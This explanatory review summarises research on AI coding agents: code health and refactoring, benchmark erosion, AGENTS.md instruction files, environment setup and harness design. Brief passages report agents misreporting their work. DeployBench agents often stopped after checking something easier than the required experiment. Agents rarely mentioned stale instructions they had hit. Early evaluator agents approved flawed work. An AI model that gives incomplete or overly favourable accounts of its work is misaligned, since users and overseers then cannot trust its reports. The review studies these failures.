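| Gemma 3 27B | 5,000 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 5,000 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5,000 | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 5,000 | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The five smaller models broke healthy files about 9 to 15 percentage points less often than other files. The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that stronger models are unaffected, because these two attempted only a fifth as many files, to save money, and broke fewer of them. Sonnet was 17% less likely to break healthy files than other files, and Claude Code was 27% less likely, both within the smaller models' range of 15% to 31%.

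Claude Code may have broken so few files partly because it changed little, mostly renaming variables and tidying the formatting. In more than 60% of the files that still passed their tests, the CodeHealth score stayed the same.

Trivedi and Schmitt's agent worked in an environment that could build and run the project, but none of the models in this study could run the tests and fix what they had broken. Most had to return a complete new file in a single response, and the researchers blocked Claude Code from running commands.

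The tasks differed too, because a model refactoring a messy file has to rewrite the messy parts, while an agent adding a feature may need to change only a few lines there. Messier files also had more to rewrite. Among the files that still passed their tests, Sonnet raised the CodeHealth score in 82% of the less healthy ones and 58% of the healthy ones.

Borg and colleagues also compared different programs instead of two versions of the same one. A hard problem may lead to messier code that would be easy to break even if it were well organised. CodeHealth was also a weak predictor of individual failures. Simple models based on CodeHealth, file length and the code's predictability to the language model scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

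The two results fit the idea that clean structure matters more when an agent can't run tests, but they are not good evidence for it because the models, tasks and programs also differed. A matched pair of repositories with the tests removed from both would give much better evidence.

### File length and the cost of review

A later study, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), measured token use instead of success. Four agents reviewed each of 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 repositories, and a fifth applied the suggested fixes. The researchers repeated the process with three models.

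For pull requests of the same size, agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens with each additional CodeHealth point, depending on the model. The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, and compounded over that gap, the reduction is roughly 22% to 35%. The agents needed more rounds to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments on it.

The association disappeared when the researchers accounted for file length. They believe poor code takes more tokens to review largely because its files are longer. If so, dividing up a long file would save tokens, but fixing its smaller flaws might not. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the agent in the BCEL example saved tokens without reading shorter files. The study is also observational, so unhealthy projects may have taken more tokens to review for some other reason.

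Other evidence on token use and success is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that agents used only about 3% more tokens when building on their own code instead of the developers', on the 325 tasks they solved from both starting points. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramirez and Ekler that compared another quality score with success on SWE-bench Lite and found that the strength of the relationship varied between models.

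### Agents extending their own code

Most long-running agents also have to change code they wrote earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how the structure of such code changes over time. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, up from 20 problems and 93 checkpoints in an earlier version.

The agent starts with an empty folder. At each checkpoint it receives a new part of the specification and the code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, and the agent can't see the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program at the start will have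 to redo much of it later.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's total complexity that comes from functions with more than 10 independent paths through them (a cyclomatic complexity above 10). Each function contributes its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines.

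Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, which contributes 20 × √100 = 200. It also has ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 2, which contribute 10 each. Erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67%. If an agent adds a feature by extending the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360 out of 460, or 78%. If it instead writes five more functions like the small ones, erosion falls to 200 out of 350, or 57%.

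Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python repositories, and verbosity was 44%, compared with 19%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints and repeated nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options.

Success also declined from the first checkpoint to the last. Across models, the rate of passing the core tests, which cover the behaviour described in the specification, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The rate of passing all of the current checkpoint's tests fell from about 26% to about 7%. The strict rate, which requires passing all the tests so far, cannot be higher than that. None of the 15 models solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 66.8% of checkpoints when only the core tests counted, 28.1% when all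 of the current checkpoint's tests counted, and 14.8% under the strict measure.

Poor structure may not be the cause of this decline, since later checkpoints may be harder and mistakes can carry over from earlier ones. In their first report on the benchmark, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2025) argued that early design decisions often determine how difficult later updates are. But in the 2026 data, erosion at one checkpoint had practically no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and a correlation of 0.17 with its cost. Program length correlated more strongly with both pass rate (−0.21) and cost (0.50).

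Erosion measures how complexity is distributed. A program can have many short functions and still be badly suited to the next requirement, so a weak correlation doesn't show that design is unimportant.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried to improve the code by changing the prompt. With the basic prompt, the agent only had to implement the specification and keep track of its dependencies. An "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions, deep nesting and unnecessary checks. A "plan-first" prompt included instructions to plan before coding and refactor afterwards.

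| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 64% | 46% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 42% | 31% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 55% | 40% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 51% | 33% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 28% | 24% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 39% | 30% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
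| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 21% | 21% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 29% | 25% | $1.61 |

With either prompt, all three models wrote cleaner code, but none solved more checkpoints. The code started out better but usually still got worse over time, except for GPT-5.4's code with the anti-slop prompt, which improved.

The lower success rates are less certain. Each result comes from one run through the benchmark, and the largest fall, for GPT-5.5 with the plan-first prompt, was from 29 solved checkpoints to 16. The prompts also changed more than the structure of the code. For example, the anti-slop prompt told agents at later checkpoints to focus only on the new features, which could have led them to neglect something else. The experiment therefore shows that these prompts did not help agents succeed, but it can't isolate the effect of the cleaner code.

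Newer models have improved little on the strict measure. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, included GPT-6 Astra in the leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page in November 2026. With a high reasoning setting, the model solved 16.3% of checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Its verbosity was 16%, below the average for the human repositories.

The low scores may arise partly because agents have to infer edge cases that the specification does not state. As in BOBA-Bench, a missed case also counts against later stages until the agent fixes it. The newer models at the top of the leaderboard have much higher core rates, mostly between 66% and 74%.

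The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at two reasoning settings. From the lower setting to the higher, erosion fell from 70% to 50% and verbosity from 35% to 24%, while the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. The agent solved 25 checkpoints at the higher setting and 28 at the lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

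## Instruction files and ready-made environments

In SlopCodeBench, prompts that asked for cleaner code changed how agents wrote but did not help them solve more checkpoints. Many developers keep similar guidance in an instruction file in the repository, which the harness loads at the start of every session. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Benchmarks seldom include such a file, but they nearly always provide a machine with the project already installed.

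### What an instruction file contains

A short file for an imaginary program that imports bank statements might look like this:

```
OVERVIEW
src/importers    one module per bank
src/reports      templates for monthly reports

COMMANDS
Install:              uv sync
Test the importers:   uv run pytest tests/importers
The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Run it only before finishing.

CONVENTIONS
Store amounts of money as whole cents, never as decimals.
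To add a bank, create a module in src/importers and list it in registry.py.
```

An agent could find most of this by itself. It could list the folders and read an existing importer to see how the program stores money. It would probably have to run the full test suite to learn that it takes 25 minutes. The file is useful to the extent that it contains things an agent would miss or take a long time to discover.

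### Developer-written and model-written files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. The researchers, mostly from ETH Zurich, used four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agents attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects without instruction files, and 138 new tasks, called CTXBench, from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed instruction files. Those files averaged 641 words.

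Each agent attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the vendor's recommended command. On CTXBench, each agent also attempted every task with the developers' file.

| Change compared with no file | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +2.5 | +20% |
| Model-written file, CTXBench | −2.0 points | +3.9 | +23% |
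| Developer-written file, CTXBench | +2.4 points | +3.3 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones by about 4.4 points (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is tentative. Using a stronger model to write the file did not reliably help. It raised the success of the two weaker models by about 2 points on SWE-bench Lite and lowered it by about 3 on CTXBench.

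The agents did act on the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which explains much of the extra cost.

The overviews of the code were less useful. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first opened a file that the developers had changed. For GPT-5.1 mini, instruction files increased that number, because the agent searched for them and reread them even though the harness had already put them in the prompt.

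### What 17 tasks can rule out

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with newer models and repeated attempts. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python projects. The agents worked under three conditions: with no guidance, with the project's whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of topic pages they could consult. For two of the projects, the topic pages were much longer than AGENTS.md. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, for a total of 288 graded runs.

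| Attempts that passed | No guidance | Full instruction file | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Khatri estimated from the data that the files changed success rates by at most 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. A 20-point change on these tasks is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with a gain or loss of 5 points, and with the 2.4-point gain in the ETH Zurich study. Effects this small can still matter in long jobs, where they compound from one request to the next.

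Even the 10-point bound is weaker than it appears, because it comes from resampling the same few tasks. On most of them, the agent always passed or always failed, whatever guidance it had. Suppose a file made the agent always pass one task in ten that it would otherwise always fail, and had no effect on the others. The true gain would be 10 points, but a random set of 15 tasks would include none of the affected tasks about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Khatri calculated that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

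Khatri also examined four failures in which the agent's code nearly passed. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a rejection. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. This conclusion rests on only four cases, but a follow-up on two of them supported it. In 36 new runs, adding the instruction file never got an agent to pass a task it had consistently failed.

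### Knowing how to run the tests

Instruction files commonly list test commands, which an agent may otherwise have to find by trial and error. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined this and other sources of waste in 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mini-SWE-agent with three models. Depending on the setup, agents repeated tests without changing their patch in 50% to 83% of tasks. These repeats accounted for at most 5.4% of the average task cost. Some followed unclear test output or indecision, and others occurred because the agent lacked information about how the project runs its tests.

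In one task, Claude Code had to fix a bug in how Django handles combined database queries. It tried eight times to run the relevant tests with `python -m django test`, which failed because Python could not find the test module. It then inspected the test folder, found Django's own script, `tests/runtests.py`, and passed all 31 tests with it. One line in an instruction file could have prevented the failed runs, but they accounted for only 3.2% of the task's cost, and the agent still fixed the bug.

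General advice saved more. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general principles, such as learning how the tests work before running them and repeating a test only after a change or new evidence. The principles clearly reduced costs in six of eight combinations of agent and benchmark, by 8% to 42%, with little change in success on tasks that had not been used to develop them. Sets of 23 to 41 more specific rules, which models had derived from earlier runs, clearly reduced costs in only three combinations. Because the seven principles were not specific to any repository, the savings did not require preparing each project separately.

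Repository-specific facts may still save time when they are hard to guess. In Khatri's experiment, the instruction file for the compiler opshin included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This comparison covered only five tasks and was not statistically significant. Codex showed no such saving.

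### Instructions that have gone out of date

A test command helps only while it is correct. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three outdated lines in the instruction files of active projects: a test command, instructions for adding a component, and the location of some code. They then had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, fix 22 small bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

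| Runs that used the outdated path | Line left outdated | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents never used the outdated code location because none of those tasks required it. After the researchers removed the procedure, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

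The test command came from pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. Its instruction file listed `pytest tests/ifds`, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026, so the command found no tests and returned an error. The agents usually piped its output through `tail`, which displays only the last few lines. The shell normally returns the exit status of the last program in a pipe, and `tail` had succeeded, so Claude Code recorded the call as a success. The output still showed that no tests had run, though Haiku often hid the error messages. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

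The agents generally noticed the problem and found the right tests within a few calls. They fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with each version of the line, so the success rate did not differ between versions. Sonnet used a median of 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command, 5.8 with the correct one and 7.8 with none. This suggests a correct command saves about two calls, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

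No agent repaired the instruction file, and only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path mentioned the mismatch in their final message, so the next session would have the same problem. This may happen often, since Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey by Treude and Baltes that found possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories.

### The case for writing instruction files

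Vendors and many developers recommend instruction files, and often give detailed advice about their form. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites the examples of keeping a file below about 300 lines and putting instructions at the end of a prompt. It notes that nobody had tested this advice by varying one feature at a time.

These experiments may have given instruction files little chance to help. Models probably saw a lot of code from SWE-bench's popular projects during training. CTXBench partly addresses this by using lesser-known projects, where the developers' files still produced no significant gain. But all of its projects use Python and mostly familiar tools, and a model had rewritten each task as a detailed description with a precise specification. The reference changes also averaged only 119 lines in two or three files, and an agent can usually learn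 what it needs for a job of that size by reading the repository.

The hidden tests also didn't check many conventions. CTXBench's tests are meant to accept any implementation that does what the task describes. The imaginary bank program would pass if its totals were right, whether it stored money as cents or decimals, even if its maintainers would reject decimals.

Instruction files can strongly affect choices like this, for better or worse. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the preferred implementation in 100% of decisions when a written standard supported it, 33% when there was no standard and 0% when the standard favoured a worse practice. They also cite a study by Xu and Wu of 40 projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code, in which Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90% of the choices.

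Evidence on speed is mixed. Mehtiyev and colleagues report that Lulla and colleagues studied 124 pull requests and found lower median running times and fewer output tokens with an AGENTS.md file. This does not necessarily contradict the higher costs in the ETH Zurich study, because total cost also includes the text an agent reads. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite Shepard and Albrecht, who refined instruction files by trying them on artificial bugs. Agents then solved more tasks, which is a reason to test a file before relying on it.

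None of the experiments that measured success rates followed an agent through a long chain of requests, where written guidance might matter more. A note about earlier requirements might have kept the agent in BOBA-Bench from breaking cleo's decorators. The progress files in Anthropic's C compiler project served a similar purpose by carrying information between sessions.

The null results are good evidence that a general overview helps little with small, well-specified Python tasks, but much weaker evidence against a short file of conventions, slow commands and other facts that aren't evident from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting developer-written files to such additional requirements and leaving out model-written files for now.

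### Installing a project from scratch

An instruction file may list the command that installs a project, but the command may fail on a new machine. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25% of R files from a research archive ran on the first attempt. It cites another in which more than 90% of published Jupyter notebooks did not document the external packages they needed.

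Installation errors can appear long after the mistake that caused them. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a system with parts in Java, Python and JavaScript. The agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, but that version lacked an old security function that the project's build tool needed. The error appeared seven commands later, when the agent tried to start the web interface, so repairing only that last command could not have solved the problem.

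HerAgent divides installation into stages and saves the machine's state after each one. If a later stage fails, it can return to the stage that caused the problem. Once installation is finished, it repeats the whole process on a clean machine to confirm that it works. The table shows HerAgent's results with GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks, including the 54 SetupBench tasks that involve setting up a repository.

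| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Single attempt, range over three rounds | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench | 54 | A command for the project's intended use works | 69–76% | 90.7% |
| Installamatic | 40 | At least one of the project's tests passes | 75–90% | 92.5% |
| Repo2Run | 420 | The test program can find or run the tests | 75–86% | 94.0% |
| ExecutionAgent | 50 | Test results match the expected counts | 64–70% | 80.0% |

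The last column is most relevant when someone can recognise a successful installation and discard the others. The extra attempts also complicate comparisons between systems. With GPT-4.1, Li and colleagues report 70.4% on SetupBench for HerAgent and 46.3% for OpenHands. But HerAgent had three tries, and its single rounds ranged from 48.1% to 64.8%, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

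### What ready-made containers hide

A project can appear to be installed when it is not ready for use. EnvBench, which has 329 Python repositories according to *SetupX* (2026), checks whether commands finish without an error and whether a program that analyses the code finds problems. *EnvPilot* (2026) criticises this method because it never runs the project's tests. It introduces AES-Bench, a set of 112 tasks in nine languages that require the agent to run at least one of the project's test suites.

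*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses 200 Python projects that needed more than a simple installation, some of them from EnvBench. Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced an environment in which the test program could find the tests for 71.5% of projects, but on average only 50.3% of a project's tests passed. The paper's own system, Graph2Env, reached 81.0% and 59.3%. Some tests might fail even on a correctly prepared machine, so 100% may not be achievable on the second measure.

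In environments that Graph2Env built successfully, 56% of the failing tests had an error type that usually meant a required service, such as a database, was not running. Another 22% had a type that usually meant a missing setting. Finding the tests does not reveal these problems because it only loads the test files. In 22 of Claude Code's 57 failed builds, the recipe it wrote could not rebuild the environment on a new machine. That problem would not stop an agent that stayed on the original machine.

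*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Agents in OpenHands had to get software from 51 research papers running on a bare Linux machine, within 10 to 60 minutes. They succeeded only if a small version of one of the paper's experiments produced the expected results. Some projects needed graphics-card drivers or a custom operating-system kernel, and ten were old enough that later software updates could have broken them.

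| Model | DeployBench tasks solved, of 51 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 (47%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 (27%) |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 (12%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 (8%) |

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, often after checking something easier than the paper's experiment. As in bug fixing, agents could run their own checks but did not always choose ones that would expose the problem.

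DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), but their DeployBench results differ by almost 20 points. Models with the same score in prepared containers can therefore differ greatly in their ability to prepare a machine. The gap between the two benchmarks does not measure the value of a ready-made container, because their tasks differ in many other ways.

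These rates may understate what the newest agents can do. To count the tests in their 200 projects, Pan and colleagues had Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 set up each project in up to three attempts, and they accepted only environments that gave a stable count. Projects that Opus 5 could not install may have been dropped, so its success in this step can't be compared with the rates above.

An agent can sometimes fix a bug even when installation fails, as Lin and colleagues showed when they banned agents from running code. The setup benchmarks end once the project runs or fails to run, so they do not measure how much a poor installation would harm later coding work.

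## Changing the software around the model

Every agent needs some harness, so researchers measure how much the choice of harness matters by running the same model on the same tasks in several of them. Capable models often get similar scores in different general-purpose harnesses, but at very different costs. There is less evidence on harnesses designed for long jobs, and the results are more mixed.

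### Three harnesses on the same 642 tasks

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, once in each of three harnesses. The first, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't limit how long a command can run.

| Tasks resolved | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
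|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Changing the harness barely affected GLM-5.3's score and changed Kimi K3's by at most 1.7 points. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 5.8 points lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the variance of the 5,778 results, which is a measure of their spread around the average. They counted a resolved task as 1 and a failure as 0. The harness's share can be found by replacing each result with the average score of its harness and calculating what fraction of the original variance remains. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Particular pairings of model and harness explained another 0.4%, and the remaining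 65% was variation between individual attempts that none of these factors explained.

A factor that explains a small share of the variance can still make a difference that matters in practice. Suppose an agent resolves 50% of tasks in one harness and 60% in another. Each task is either resolved or not, so results vary a lot within each harness, and the choice of harness explains only 1% of the variance (0.05² divided by 0.55 × 0.45). In the experiment, the harnesses averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, so the 0.3% of variance corresponds to a gap of up to three percentage points.

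The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Without Inkling, the choice of model would have explained almost nothing. A harness may help with some tasks and hurt with others, but with one attempt per task, the researchers can't distinguish this from chance. Kimi K3 resolved 20 tasks only in mini-SWE-agent and 10 only in Pi.

The calculation covers only success and failure, but harnesses can also differ in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per resolved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

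Agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, for all three models. Doubling the odds would raise a 90% chance of success to about 95%. This correlation may not mean that a final test run helps. An agent that is stuck or has used up its 50 minutes may never run a final test. Dan and colleagues adjusted for harness, programming language and length of run, but harder tasks could still explain part of the link. In BOBA-Bench, submissions that passed their last test run still failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions in general.

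### Large changes from written proposals

When agents already score above 95%, a better harness can improve little. Agents do far worse on the benchmark in *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It is built from enhancement proposals, the documents in which open-source communities explain a change they want and its overall design. For example, Python's proposal 617 describes a new parser, the component that reads source code, but developers still have to work out how to connect it to the rest of the system.

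LoLBench has 100 tasks from 29 systems, including Kubernetes and OpenJDK. The average system has 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' own changes averaged about 5,500 lines in 65 files. Peng and colleagues combined six models with five harnesses. Two combinations were unavailable, which left 28 agents. Each agent attempted every task once, offline, with a six-hour limit.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest resolve rate, 14%, in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The average across all agents was 3.4%. The table shows the share of proposal sections for which all the fail-to-pass tests passed, which is a less strict measure.

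| Proposal sections completed | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Pi | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.3% | – | 16.2% | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 13.6% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.1% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

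Peng and colleagues compared the influence of models and harnesses using the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. The scores of different models in the same harness had an average relative standard deviation of 62%, compared with 24% for the same model in different harnesses. This calculation uses only the four models that ran in all five harnesses. Including Opus 5, which scored highest in every harness it ran in, would probably increase the variation across models.

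Costs again differed more than success rates. Opus 5 resolved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but an average attempt cost $15.30 and took about an hour in Claude Code, compared with $43.60 and about three hours in mini-SWE-agent. A harness can also fail with a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no usable attempt on 49 tasks in OpenCode, mostly because it ran out of time before submitting anything.

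The agents often failed to find all the code that needed changing. Before reaching a first complete solution, they spent 60% of their turns looking for relevant code, yet nearly all of them edited only 37% to 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because an agent's design may not have required changes to some of the other files.

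Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution.

| Tasks resolved | Proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

The extra information raised Opus 5's resolve rate by 20 points, while the rate differed by only four points between its best and worst harnesses. The extra information revealed part of the developers' design, which a user normally couldn't supply. But the results suggest that, on large changes to unfamiliar systems, a more precise specification can help much more than a different general-purpose harness.

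### Poor matches between model and harness

The gaps can be much larger with small models. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three open-weight models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task. Each model can run on a single high-end graphics card.

| Tasks resolved, of 100 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
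| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |

The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 28 to 44 points, and no harness was best for every model. Part of this gap arose because the researchers ran Agentless without its usual step of generating many patches and testing them, and AutoCodeRover without its regression tests. Without these two harnesses, the gap for GLM-4.7-Flash shrinks from 28 points to 9, but it is still 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral Small.

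Qwen3-Coder-Next did especially badly in SWE-agent. In 95% of its failures there, it got stuck or used up its budget, and it consumed 87.8 million tokens for every task it resolved, compared with 9.5 million in mini-SWE-agent. This may partly reflect the harnesses' different time and step limits. The model's developers had reported scores between 70.6% and 71.3% in three harnesses, which suggests that a very low score can come from a bad setup. Devstral Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers worked with the model's developers.

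Even the adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can greatly change a score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In the paper's own comparison of seven models on 45 hard tasks, no harness was consistently ahead.

### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

General-purpose harnesses mostly run one model in one loop. For longer jobs, some developers divide the work among several agents. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic describes a harness for building complete web applications from a short request. It works in four steps:

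1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoids detailed technical decisions, because a mistake at this point would affect all the later work.
2. A builder proposes what to make in the next stage, called a sprint, and how to check it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree.
3. The builder writes the code for one feature, checks its own work and hands it over.
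4. The evaluator opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It grades the functionality, product depth, visual design and code quality. If any grade is too low, the sprint fails and the builder receives a list of problems to fix.

The engineer asked both a single agent and the full harness to build a program for making retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 each time. The single agent finished in 20 minutes for $9, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. Its planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The resulting games were playable, although one level had a wall the player couldn't jump over.

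The evaluator found specific faults that the builder could fix. For example, it found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the start and end of the mouse drag. The evaluator's instructions had to be revised several times before it reached this standard. Early versions found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, much like the lenient reviewers in BOBA-Bench.

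This comparison involved one project, and the engineer who designed the harness also judged the results. The full harness had a longer specification and an outside check, and it cost 22 times as much. A single agent with the same budget and the planner's specification might also have produced a working game.

### Removing parts for a newer model

Each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and a newer model may not need it. An earlier Anthropic harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly restarted the agent with a written handover, because the model tended to finish too soon as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so the new harness ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

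The full harness was slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. Cutting many parts at once gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so the engineer then removed them one at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave the engineer another reason to simplify. The new model could work for more than two hours without sprints, but without the planner it built applications with fewer features. The evaluator now checked the application after a complete round of building instead of grading each sprint. It had become an unnecessary expense for easier tasks, but it still found important omissions in harder ones.

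The engineer tested the simplified version with a request for a music production program that runs in the browser.

| Phase | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| Building, three rounds | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
| Evaluation, three rounds | 25 minutes | $10.39 |

Evaluation accounted for only about 8% of the cost, and the evaluator still caught serious gaps with Opus 4.6. In the first round, it found that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button didn't capture any sound. The engineer tried the two versions of the harness on different applications, so the lower total cost doesn't show how much the simplification saved.

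### Keeping notes on the state of a project

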